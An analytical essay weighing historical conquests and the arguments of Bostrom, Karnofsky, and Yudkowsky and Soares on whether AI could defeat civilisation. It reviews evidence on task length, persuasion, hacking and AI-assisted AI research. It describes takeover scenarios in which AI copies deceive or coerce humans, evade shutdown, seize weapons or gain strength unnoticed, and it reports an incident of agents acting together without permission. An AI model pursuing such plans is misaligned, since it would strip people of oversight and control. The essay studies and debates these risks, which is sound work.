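Spanish weapons were better than Aztec ones, but how much better is debatable. Kokotajlo points out that guns were slow to reload, that most of the fighting was with swords, and that many Spaniards gave up metal armour for local cloth armour. But people in Mexico and Peru had never faced horses, steel blades or handguns. Afonso had less of an advantage, since some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

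Kokotajlo then asks what would have happened if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, and infers that the Spaniards must also have had better strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks they learned from earlier conquests. Another explanation is that the warriors would have come from a particular city, and that city's old enemies might not have wanted to follow them, whereas an outsider can sometimes unite groups that would never accept one another as leaders.

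On either explanation, the Spaniards did not win by reasoning better. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might give an AI what experience gave the conquistadors. That may be true, but their victories can't confirm it, because none of the conquistadors had superior intelligence.

### Victories that pay for the next one

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described a takeover as a diplomatic process. A conqueror doesn't have to defeat everyone at once. After each victory, more people decide to join the conqueror's side, and these new allies help win the next battle.

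A hypothetical force of 1,000 that grows by half after every victory will have about 130,000 fighters after twelve victories. If it instead loses a fifth of its strength each time, it will have about 70. The force's original size matters much less than whether it gains more fighters from each victory than it loses.

But the force has to keep winning, and Cortés and Pizarro both came close to losing everything. With a 90% chance of winning each battle, it has only a 28% chance of winning twelve in a row. An early defeat can also drive away allies who joined because they expected the force to win.

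The English East India Company later grew in a similar way, using money as well as soldiers. It won the battle of Plassey in 1757 with the help of bribery and credit from Indian bankers, and then gained control of Bengal. By the 1790s it had more revenue than any other power in India. An agent that captured one rich institution might use it to capture the next, though the victory at Plassey also depended on decades of trade and on help from the British navy.

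In most places, Europeans at first had much less success than Cortés. *Myths of military revolution* argues that new weapons and tactics had little to do with European expansion before the Industrial Revolution. Europeans depended on local allies and, above all, deferred to states that were too strong to fight. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review of a book by Jason Sharman, adds that in this period Europeans built large land empires only in the Americas, and mostly held small coastal settlements in Africa and Asia.

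Afonso's success fits this pattern. He took ports and left the great inland empires alone. Kokotajlo says Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but that year he failed to capture Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea.

Kokotajlo anticipated the charge that he had picked convenient examples. He had known only about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that he would find a similar conqueror from the same period, and quickly found Afonso. This is better than collecting favourite stories, but he was looking for a success. When someone at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas and died, often of starvation, without finding much. He thought there had probably been failed attempts on India too.

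Narváez's expedition was one of the failures. In 1528 he led about 300 men into Florida in search of another rich empire. Only four of them survived to reach Mexico, eight years later.

Europe's military advantage grew much larger after it industrialised. alyssavance noted that by 1900 European forces could lose fewer than one soldier for every hundred they killed. In 1893 the Ndebele king, in what is now Zimbabwe, had about 20,000 men with rifles but little training, and a much smaller colonial force defeated his army with machine guns. An agent with weapons that far ahead of its opponents' would need fewer allies. But the machine guns came from an industrial economy, which an agent starting from a weak position wouldn't have.

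### How the Nazis came to power

alyssavance's main example was the Nazi party, whose leaders took over Germany while believing absurd things. The post attributed this to skills such as shouting at crowds, which it contrasted with deliberate thought.

Several commenters replied that Hitler had thought very carefully about shouting at crowds. One said that he took lessons in it and watched recordings of himself to improve his technique. Another said that he and his propaganda chief, Joseph Goebbels, went over his speeches afterwards to see which passages had worked. If so, he was rational about how to persuade people, testing his methods against evidence, while holding beliefs about race that no evidence could support.

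Oratory can't have been the main reason the party rose when it did, though. Hitler was already a practised speaker when his attempted coup failed in 1923, and the Nazis won only 2.6% of the vote in the 1928 election. Then the Depression came, and unemployment in Germany rose from under 2 million to about 6 million. The Nazis won 18.3% in 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932. A commenter on the alyssavance post made the same point, saying that 25% unemployment tends to discredit established doctrines.

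The party did not win power by votes alone either. Its share of the vote fell to 33.1% in November 1932. Two months later, President Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor because conservative politicians had persuaded him that they could keep Hitler under control. Like the Tlaxcaltecs, they thought they were using a newcomer for their own ends. The conservatives had much less excuse, because Hitler had already tried to overthrow the government and had published his aims.

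The commenters also disagreed about whether the regime was competent once it was in power. alyssavance cited the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, which portray senior Nazis as inept men who spent their time fighting one another. Another commenter had read *The Wages of Destruction*, Adam Tooze's history of the Nazi economy, which argues that Speer exaggerated the earlier chaos to take credit for ending it. According to the commenter, Tooze found the regime about as efficient as other governments. Speer had a motive to distort the record, so his memoirs are poor evidence of incompetence. But even if Tooze is right, the regime's competence at running factories doesn't show that its war aims were sensible.

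The Nazi regime lasted twelve years and ended in total defeat. One commenter observed that it did lasting damage to its own cause of white supremacy. Hitler took over a country despite his beliefs, but they helped determine whom he fought, which contributed greatly to his destruction. The case is evidence that irrational people can seize institutions during a crisis, but much weaker evidence that they can defeat a civilisation that has organised against them.

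alyssavance also claimed not to know of any group that had achieved something similar by careful thought. A commenter suggested the founders of the United States, who went from being colonial subjects to running a sovereign country between 1775 and 1790. They are a good counterexample, though they had colonial assemblies behind them from the start and France as an ally.

### The movements that lost

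Most extreme movements never come close to power, and few people remember them. This distorts any argument that begins with the winners.

Reckless movements can make up most of the winners simply because there are so many of them, as in the earlier example of irrational people seizing countries. Suppose 20 careful movements each have a 5% chance of taking over a country, and 480 reckless ones each have a 1% chance. On average, one careful movement and about five reckless ones succeed.

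alyssavance expected winners to be unusually rational if rationality matters much. Here they are, but only compared with the right group. Careful movements make up 4% of those that tried and about 17% of those that won. A commenter made this point about coups, saying that successful plotters should be more rational than other plotters, but not necessarily more rational than people in general. Sensible people mostly stay away from coups, because the usual result is prison or death.

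The historian therefore needs a list of those who failed. It would include Narváez among the conquistadors and, in German politics, the many other nationalist groups of the 1920s, some of which had beliefs as strange and speakers as loud as the Nazis'. Nobody in the 2009 discussion had compiled such a list, so the Nazi case couldn't show how much rationality helps.

### Test scores, incomes and nations

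Data on large numbers of ordinary people avoid this problem because they include people who failed. But they usually measure intelligence rather than rationality, and income rather than power, so they are only indirect evidence on the question.

In 2007 Tarmo Strenze combined the results of many studies that followed people over time. Intelligence test scores had a correlation of about 0.2 with later income, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If test scores and income both follow a bell curve, someone who scores higher than 98% of people would typically earn more than about 66% of them. The correlation with education was much stronger, at over 0.5.

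The people who run large organisations are clever, but seldom exceptionally so. In 2018 Renée Adams and colleagues published a study of Swedish men who had taken a cognitive test for military service. The typical chief executive of a large company had scored in the top 17%, but hardly any of the men who scored that well ran a large company.

These figures fit Patel's view that power depends mostly on authority and trust, but they don't show what would happen far outside the human range. An effect that is small between the 50th and 98th percentiles could become large for a mind that can do things no human can, or it could stay small if the main obstacle is getting people to cooperate.

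Intelligence may matter more for groups, as Patel argued, citing the economist Garett Jones. A nation's average test score is strongly linked to its wealth. In *Hive Mind* (2015), Jones argues that this is because people with higher scores tend to save more, cooperate more and support better policies, all of which also benefit their neighbours.

Teamwork is another part of his explanation. Suppose a product takes ten steps, each done by a different worker, and one mistake ruins it. If every worker gets their step right 95% of the time, about 60% of the products are good. Replacing one worker with someone who is right 99% of the time raises this to only 62%. If all ten workers are that good, it rises to 90%. A very able person therefore gains little in an average team, while a whole team of able people does far better.

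The international data behind Jones's thesis are much less reliable than this arithmetic. The best-known collection of national IQ scores, which Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002, covered 185 countries but had test results for only 81. They estimated the rest, mostly from neighbouring countries. Some of the results came from small or unrepresentative groups. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues found that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out many African samples with higher averages, and questioned whether the tests measured the same ability in Africa as in Europe.

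Jones also relies on international school tests, which use better samples. But higher scores can be a result of wealth as well as a cause of it. Average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade in many countries during the twentieth century, as people became healthier and spent longer at school. So cross-country comparisons alone can't show how much richer a country would become if its people were cleverer.

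### Stories with one cause and no failures

A historical example can make a claim look better tested than it is. Cortés took an empire with 500 men, but he also had tens of thousands of allies and the help of a smallpox epidemic, and other Spaniards died on failed expeditions to Florida. His conquest is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a superior mind could take over our civilisation. The warning signs are that an argument gives a single cause for an outcome and lists only winners. The opposite argument, that the Nazis were fools and so intelligence doesn't matter, has both faults too.

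The first claim would be more useful if it said who in our civilisation might side with the agent, as the Tlaxcaltecs sided with Cortés, and what they would hope to gain. We could then ask whether they would recognise the danger sooner than the Tlaxcaltecs did, and what happened to others who had tried the same thing.

The lone human most resembles the leader of a small movement, and nearly all such movements fail unless a crisis and powerful allies help them. The lone transhuman might do as Cortés did and make itself valuable to one side in an existing conflict, but its allies could read about Cortés and see the danger. Only the copies resemble a species. If each could pass on everything it learned, they could build up shared knowledge as humans did, perhaps much faster.

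## Applying the test to AI

A company that has trained an AI system can run many copies of it at once, so the third test case is most likely to become real through AI. There are three well-known arguments that AI could defeat humanity. One depends on a head start, one on numbers, and one on methods that humans can't foresee. Each has several premises, and good evidence for one premise may have no bearing on the others.

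### A head start that grows

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a lead in a few skills could give an AI a decisive strategic advantage. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- One project builds an AI that is better than people at improving AI.
- Each improvement makes the next one come sooner, so the project pulls far ahead of its rivals.
- The AI uses its lead in this skill to acquire others, such as hacking, persuasion, planning and inventing weapons.
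- It turns these skills into control of the world before anyone can stop it.

The second premise depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first improvement takes a month, and each improvement cuts the time that later work takes by 10%. The second then takes 0.9 months, the third takes 0.81, and the total stays under ten months however many follow. Now suppose each improvement also needs 20% more work than the one before. The second then takes 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08 months, the third takes about 1.17, and progress slows even though the AI keeps getting more helpful.

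A head start also gives a bigger advantage when progress is fast. If the ability of AI systems doubles every year, a project three months ahead has an AI about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes the AI 8 times as capable, and if ability doubles every week, about 8,000 times as capable.

Robin Hanson, the economist who commented on the 2009 post, has long argued against this picture, including in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He doubts that one small project could outgrow the rest of the world economy. Farming and industry made economies grow much faster, but other people copied the new methods or bought the products, so no single farm or factory overtook everyone else. Progress usually comes from many small improvements by different people, and a project that kept its own improvements secret would still need other people's.

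Suppose a project starts with a ten-thousandth of the world's output and doubles its output every month. If the rest of the world stands still, the project catches up in just over 13 months. If the rest of the world grows by 50% each month, by copying the project's ideas and trading with it, catching up takes about 32 months. By then its rivals will also be far more powerful than they are today.

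Hanson's reply is strong against a single project that overtakes the world from a small start. It doesn't help much if AI systems spread through the whole economy and then turn against people together, because the copying and trading he describes would have spread those systems.

Bostrom's last premise needs separate support, because an AI that leads in research does not yet control anything. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, consider human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. Yet even they list turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge for an American project to dominate the world through AI.

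Nuclear weapons are the clearest obstacle. An AI might look for a way to destroy another country's submarines and missile launchers before they could fire. Fearon has argued that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence, and has asked how anyone can usefully define something we can't yet conceive of. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right, but this doesn't show that the threat is probable.

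### Hundreds of millions of copies

AIs might also win without being cleverer than people, if there were enough of them. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes.

He started from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Using figures adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running it would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computers that trained it could then run it for

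10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

They could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves.

The result is sensitive to both assumptions. If running each copy took ten times as much computing, which is closer to the central estimate in Cotra's report, there would be 30 million copies. If training instead took ten times as much, there would be ten times as many copies, because the company would need more computers for training and could use them all to run the AI afterwards. Karnofsky notes that the report's central assumptions together would give a higher figure than his.

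In the rest of Karnofsky's argument, the copies earn money and rent more computers until there are billions of them. They pay, deceive or threaten some humans into helping, and find places to run where nobody can shut them down. Finally, they build or take over enough weapons to defeat everyone else. Karnofsky deliberately leaves aside why they would want to do this, and assumes that they would work together.

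Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object that the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can do. Besides computers and electricity, each copy often needs permissions and local information to do anything useful. Copies may also coordinate badly and make the same mistakes.

Suppose any one checker has a 10% chance of missing a flaw in a plan. If ten people check the plan independently, the chance that they all miss the flaw is one in ten billion. If the checkers are copies of an AI with exactly the same blind spot, the chance that they all miss it is still 10%, however many copies there are.

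Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Like Patel, they distinguish intelligence from power, and think that people's power comes mainly from technology, which now includes AI. They also expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI throughout the economy, and think that people can limit AI systems' power. Three hundred million AIs without authority over anything would be much less dangerous than three hundred million officials and engineers.

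Karnofsky's best answer is that people will choose to give AI the authority because it pays. A company that lets AI run its warehouses may undercut one that keeps a person in charge of every decision. So Narayanan and Kapoor's reply depends partly on whether firms and governments can keep to limits that would cost each of them money, and civilisations often handle that kind of problem badly.

Karnofsky also considers whether AI systems from different companies would keep each other in check. He thinks this wouldn't help if the AIs sided with each other against humans. But the reasons to expect cooperation are much stronger for copies of one system than for AIs trained separately by rival companies. Separately trained AIs may have different goals, and one may gain more by reporting a conspiracy than by joining it.

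### A defeat nobody can describe in advance

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even though nobody can say how. Their argument has four main premises:

- A superintelligence would be better than humanity at almost every kind of thinking.
- It would have goals that conflict with ours, because developers can't reliably control which goals an AI ends up with.
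- There are powerful technologies and methods that people haven't discovered, and it would discover some of them first.
- At least one of these would let it win from wherever it started.

We can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur, even though we can't predict its moves, because we have seen the results of many other games. Some people argue that we can predict a superintelligence's victory over a civilisation in the same way, but nobody has seen such a contest. Even a very strong chess program loses if it starts with too few pieces, and a superintelligence might likewise lose if it starts with too few resources.

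The third premise is plausible, since nobody in 1800 could have listed nuclear weapons among the dangers of the next two centuries. The fourth is harder to support, because nuclear weapons took an enormous industrial effort to build, and knowing how to make one wouldn't have helped anyone without uranium.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, took the opposite approach in 2025 by starting from known dangers. They considered whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that this would be extremely hard, since humans are numerous, adaptable and spread across the world, but couldn't rule it out. The AI would need to have extinction as a goal, gain control of important physical systems, get help from people or avoid their notice, and keep running without people to maintain it.

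The RAND study is a useful check on stories in which an AI kills everyone as soon as it decides to. But extinction is a much harder goal than control. An AI that ruled every government and left all eight billion people alive would have outmatched the civilisation completely. The study also can't assess undiscovered dangers, which are the ones Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

Sienicki and Sienicki reply more generally that solving technical problems is different from acting effectively when others respond. A chemist looking for a new drug may fail a thousand times, but the molecules don't adapt and nobody tries to stop the work. An AI trying to seize a government has to anticipate people who are trying to stop it, and change its plans when they do something unexpected. Anyone who describes a successful takeover therefore has to explain why the AI would be good at this as well as at technical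 problems.

An AI that was better than people at almost every kind of thinking would presumably be good at dealing with opponents too. The distinction between this skill and technical ability matters more when we interpret evidence, because we can't assume that a program that solves hard technical problems is equally good at dealing with opponents. Sienicki and Sienicki also list autonomy, resources, authority and coordination as sources of power. They don't specify how much each contributes, so we can use their list to find gaps in a scenario but not to estimate how likely it is.

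The premise about goals is also open to dispute. Rendall and colleagues point out that power, resources and survival would help an AI achieve almost any goal, so an AI might seek them without any hostility towards humans. Mathematical results support this for the best strategies in some simple models, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that real AI systems don't necessarily learn those strategies.

### What the two sides disagree about

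Measurements of today's AI systems can settle only part of this dispute. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On the risk of human extinction, they paired 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and found that about 82% of the pairs they compared contradicted each other.

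The two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen later and what would cause it, and rarely about what AI could do at the time. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the state of the technology and both considered extinction unacceptable, but they disagreed about how quickly AI would improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

One podcast isn't a representative sample of experts, and the language models had to infer premises the speakers left unstated. Still, the result suggests that a new test score will change few minds unless it bears on one of these forecasts or causes.

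### How long a task AI can finish

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures how long a task an AI can complete. It times skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time.

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could do tasks that took a person about 4 minutes. GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The task length grew 180-fold in just under three years, doubling about every five months.

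The latest figures are very uncertain, because the best systems can do nearly all of METR's tasks. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. A later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed some tasks of about 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, but METR again warned that measurements at this length were noisy.

A 50% success rate is also low for a dangerous plan. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this earlier model managed tasks of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. If a plan has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the whole plan has about an 11% chance. An AI that can notice its mistakes and try again will do much better, but it may not get to try again if a mistake alerts the people it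 is trying to deceive.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. Lee points out that real jobs often involve other people, unclear goals and results that are open to dispute. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that in real research the AI could only handle much shorter tasks than the forecasts implied, and that the gap widened between June and October. These findings weaken predictions that AI will soon do years of work alone. They don't show that progress has stopped, and Naam calls the real-world abilities impressive.

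### Games and software that don't fight back

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did well on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar situations. The test has an AI play simple games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the aim. Human testers can solve essentially all of the games. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under standard conditions, when it couldn't.

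This is relevant to the claim that an AI could learn quickly from little evidence. Astra also needed fewer moves than a typical human tester on 96% of the levels. But each game has fixed rules that a player can discover by trial and error, whereas a government under attack can change its rules as soon as it notices that someone has worked them out.

Astra's results in computer security are better evidence for Bostrom's premise about hacking. It scored 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws, and OpenAI says that during testing it found and used two previously unreported flaws in Google's V8 browser engine. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" under its safety rules, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems largely by itself.

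A hidden software flaw stays the same while an AI looks for it, so finding one doesn't test how the AI would handle people who can disconnect machines, change passwords and ask for help. Security researchers often practise on simulated networks called cyber ranges. A range with defenders who respond to an intruder tests more of what a takeover would require than finding software flaws does.

In July 2026, many AI agents acted together without permission in an incident involving OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI systems sometimes knowingly break rules. It also gives some support to Karnofsky's assumption that AIs would coordinate, though acting together once is much easier than staying organised while governments try to stop them.

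### Arguing with debaters and fundraisers

An AI that depends on people has to get them to help it, so evidence on persuasion is particularly relevant. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. In the first experiment, conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

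The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Many later returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
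|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who started out opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of the estimates was higher than the AI's.

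The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims.

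So the results don't show that the AI understood people better than the debaters did. This matters less in practice, because a real AI wouldn't have to slow down. Karnofsky's 300 million copies could in principle hold a 14-minute conversation with everyone on Earth in under seven hours. But most people would have to agree to talk to an AI that wanted something from them, and the participants in these experiments were paid volunteers.

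The effects had also faded at a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. An AI that needed loyal supporters would therefore have to keep persuading them.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. They gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI than after a neutral chat, but only about 7 pence more after talking to professional canvassers. The difference had disappeared about four and a half months later.

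Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The donations count slightly against this prediction, but giving away 21 pence is a very small sacrifice. Someone who gives a few pence to a children's charity may still refuse to betray their employer or their country.

The experiments also had no one arguing for the other side. During a real attempt to take power, opponents could warn people about the AI and use AI systems of their own. According to Koçak and colleagues, LeCun expects people's AI assistants to block manipulative messages much as a spam filter blocks spam. That would help only if the assistants were good enough and kept serving their owners' interests.

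### AI that helps to build AI

Bostrom's argument depends most on whether AI can speed up its own development. Tests of AI working alone have shown fairly small gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment based on a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of work to make the training 1% faster.

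METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve the volunteers' best method. The two most successful, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved it by about 1% and 1.5%. At the estimated human rate, spending $10,000 on people would have improved it by about 4%. AI was better value than people only up to a spend of roughly $3,300 at most. Newer models may do better, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

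AI has made a larger difference when it works with people. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published its findings in November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, again with great uncertainty. Staff told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant and did not leave it to do research alone.

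Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, with some saying that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Both figures could be true. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would take 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the job would be only about 2.2 times as fast. For a much larger speedup, AI would have to take over some of the work that people still do at the old speed.

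METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders can't easily check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

Zvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that simply extending the trend would lead in less than a year to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better ones. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Extending the trend assumes that the remaining human work can also speed up, and the published evidence is weakest on that point.

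A doubling in speed is good evidence that AI can contribute to AI progress, but it is not enough to support Bostrom's argument. If a company works twice as fast, a three-month lead is worth what a six-month lead used to be. That could be very valuable in business, but it is far smaller than the thousandfold advantages that would come from progress doubling every week.

### Whether the civilisation responds

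Developers have responded to some of these dangers. OpenAI limited Astra's most dangerous security abilities to a small group of approved users. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower progress in AI before the results came out.

Outside reviewers have also criticised the companies. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from automated AI research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. But these reviewers depend on the companies for access and can't make a company stop. Business incentives also discourage restraint, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR's review.

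Governments have a similar problem. Rendall and colleagues describe an American administration determined to win a race with China and to remove regulations it considers unnecessary. They quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think China doesn't yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, but that an American race could change this. Like the farmers with their wells, each country might then keep racing because it expected the other to.

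An AI that wanted to gain strength unnoticed would benefit from this competition, since governments would be paying to make it more capable. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that leaders would attack a rival's AI programme in time to prevent a decisive advantage. Leaders may dismiss the danger as science fiction, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. This doubt is reasonable for attacks on another country, but a government could shut down a data centre on its own territory without risking nuclear war.

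Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch": the laws, monitoring and technical means to halt dangerous AI development whenever they decide to. This would partly solve the problem of responding too slowly, because governments wouldn't have to start from nothing in an emergency, but they would still have to agree that an emergency had begun.

People could also lose control gradually, as the farmers lost the water in their wells. A company can usually justify giving its AI system slightly more authority each month. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that people may eventually lose the knowledge and staff they need to manage without such systems, even if they keep a legal right to switch them off. For example, a hospital that no longer has anyone who can schedule operations by hand may keep using a system it doesn't trust.

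### From test scores to power

Many arguments about AI go directly from what a system can do in a test to what it could do to a civilisation. For example, someone might argue that an AI could shut down a country because it finds flaws that no human found. That may be true, but the argument again leaves out what the defenders would do, such as restarting the power stations. It also leaves out how the AI would keep its own computers running without electricity.

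Sceptics make a similar mistake when they treat a failed test as a permanent limit. Someone who argued in 2023 that AI could only do tasks lasting a few minutes was right about GPT-4 but wrong about systems released less than three years later. Predictions in either direction are easier to judge when forecasters state which premise the test supports, how old the result is, and whether anyone was trying to make the AI fail.

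As of December 2026, there is good evidence for the premises about technical skill, some for the premise that AI speeds up AI research, and a little for the premise that many agents can act together. The later premises are largely untested. We don't know whether AI systems would consistently pursue goals that conflict with ours, stay united for months, or keep enough computers running while governments tried to shut them down.

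A lone rational human gains less from AI than it might seem, because their opponents can use the same tools and usually have more money to spend on them. A single AI with ordinary starting resources would resemble the lone transhuman, but it would have an obvious reason to copy itself, so it might not stay alone for long. A group of copies would have the best chance of the three, particularly if people had already given them authority over companies, weapons and power supplies. They would then start with many of the civilisation's usual advantages.
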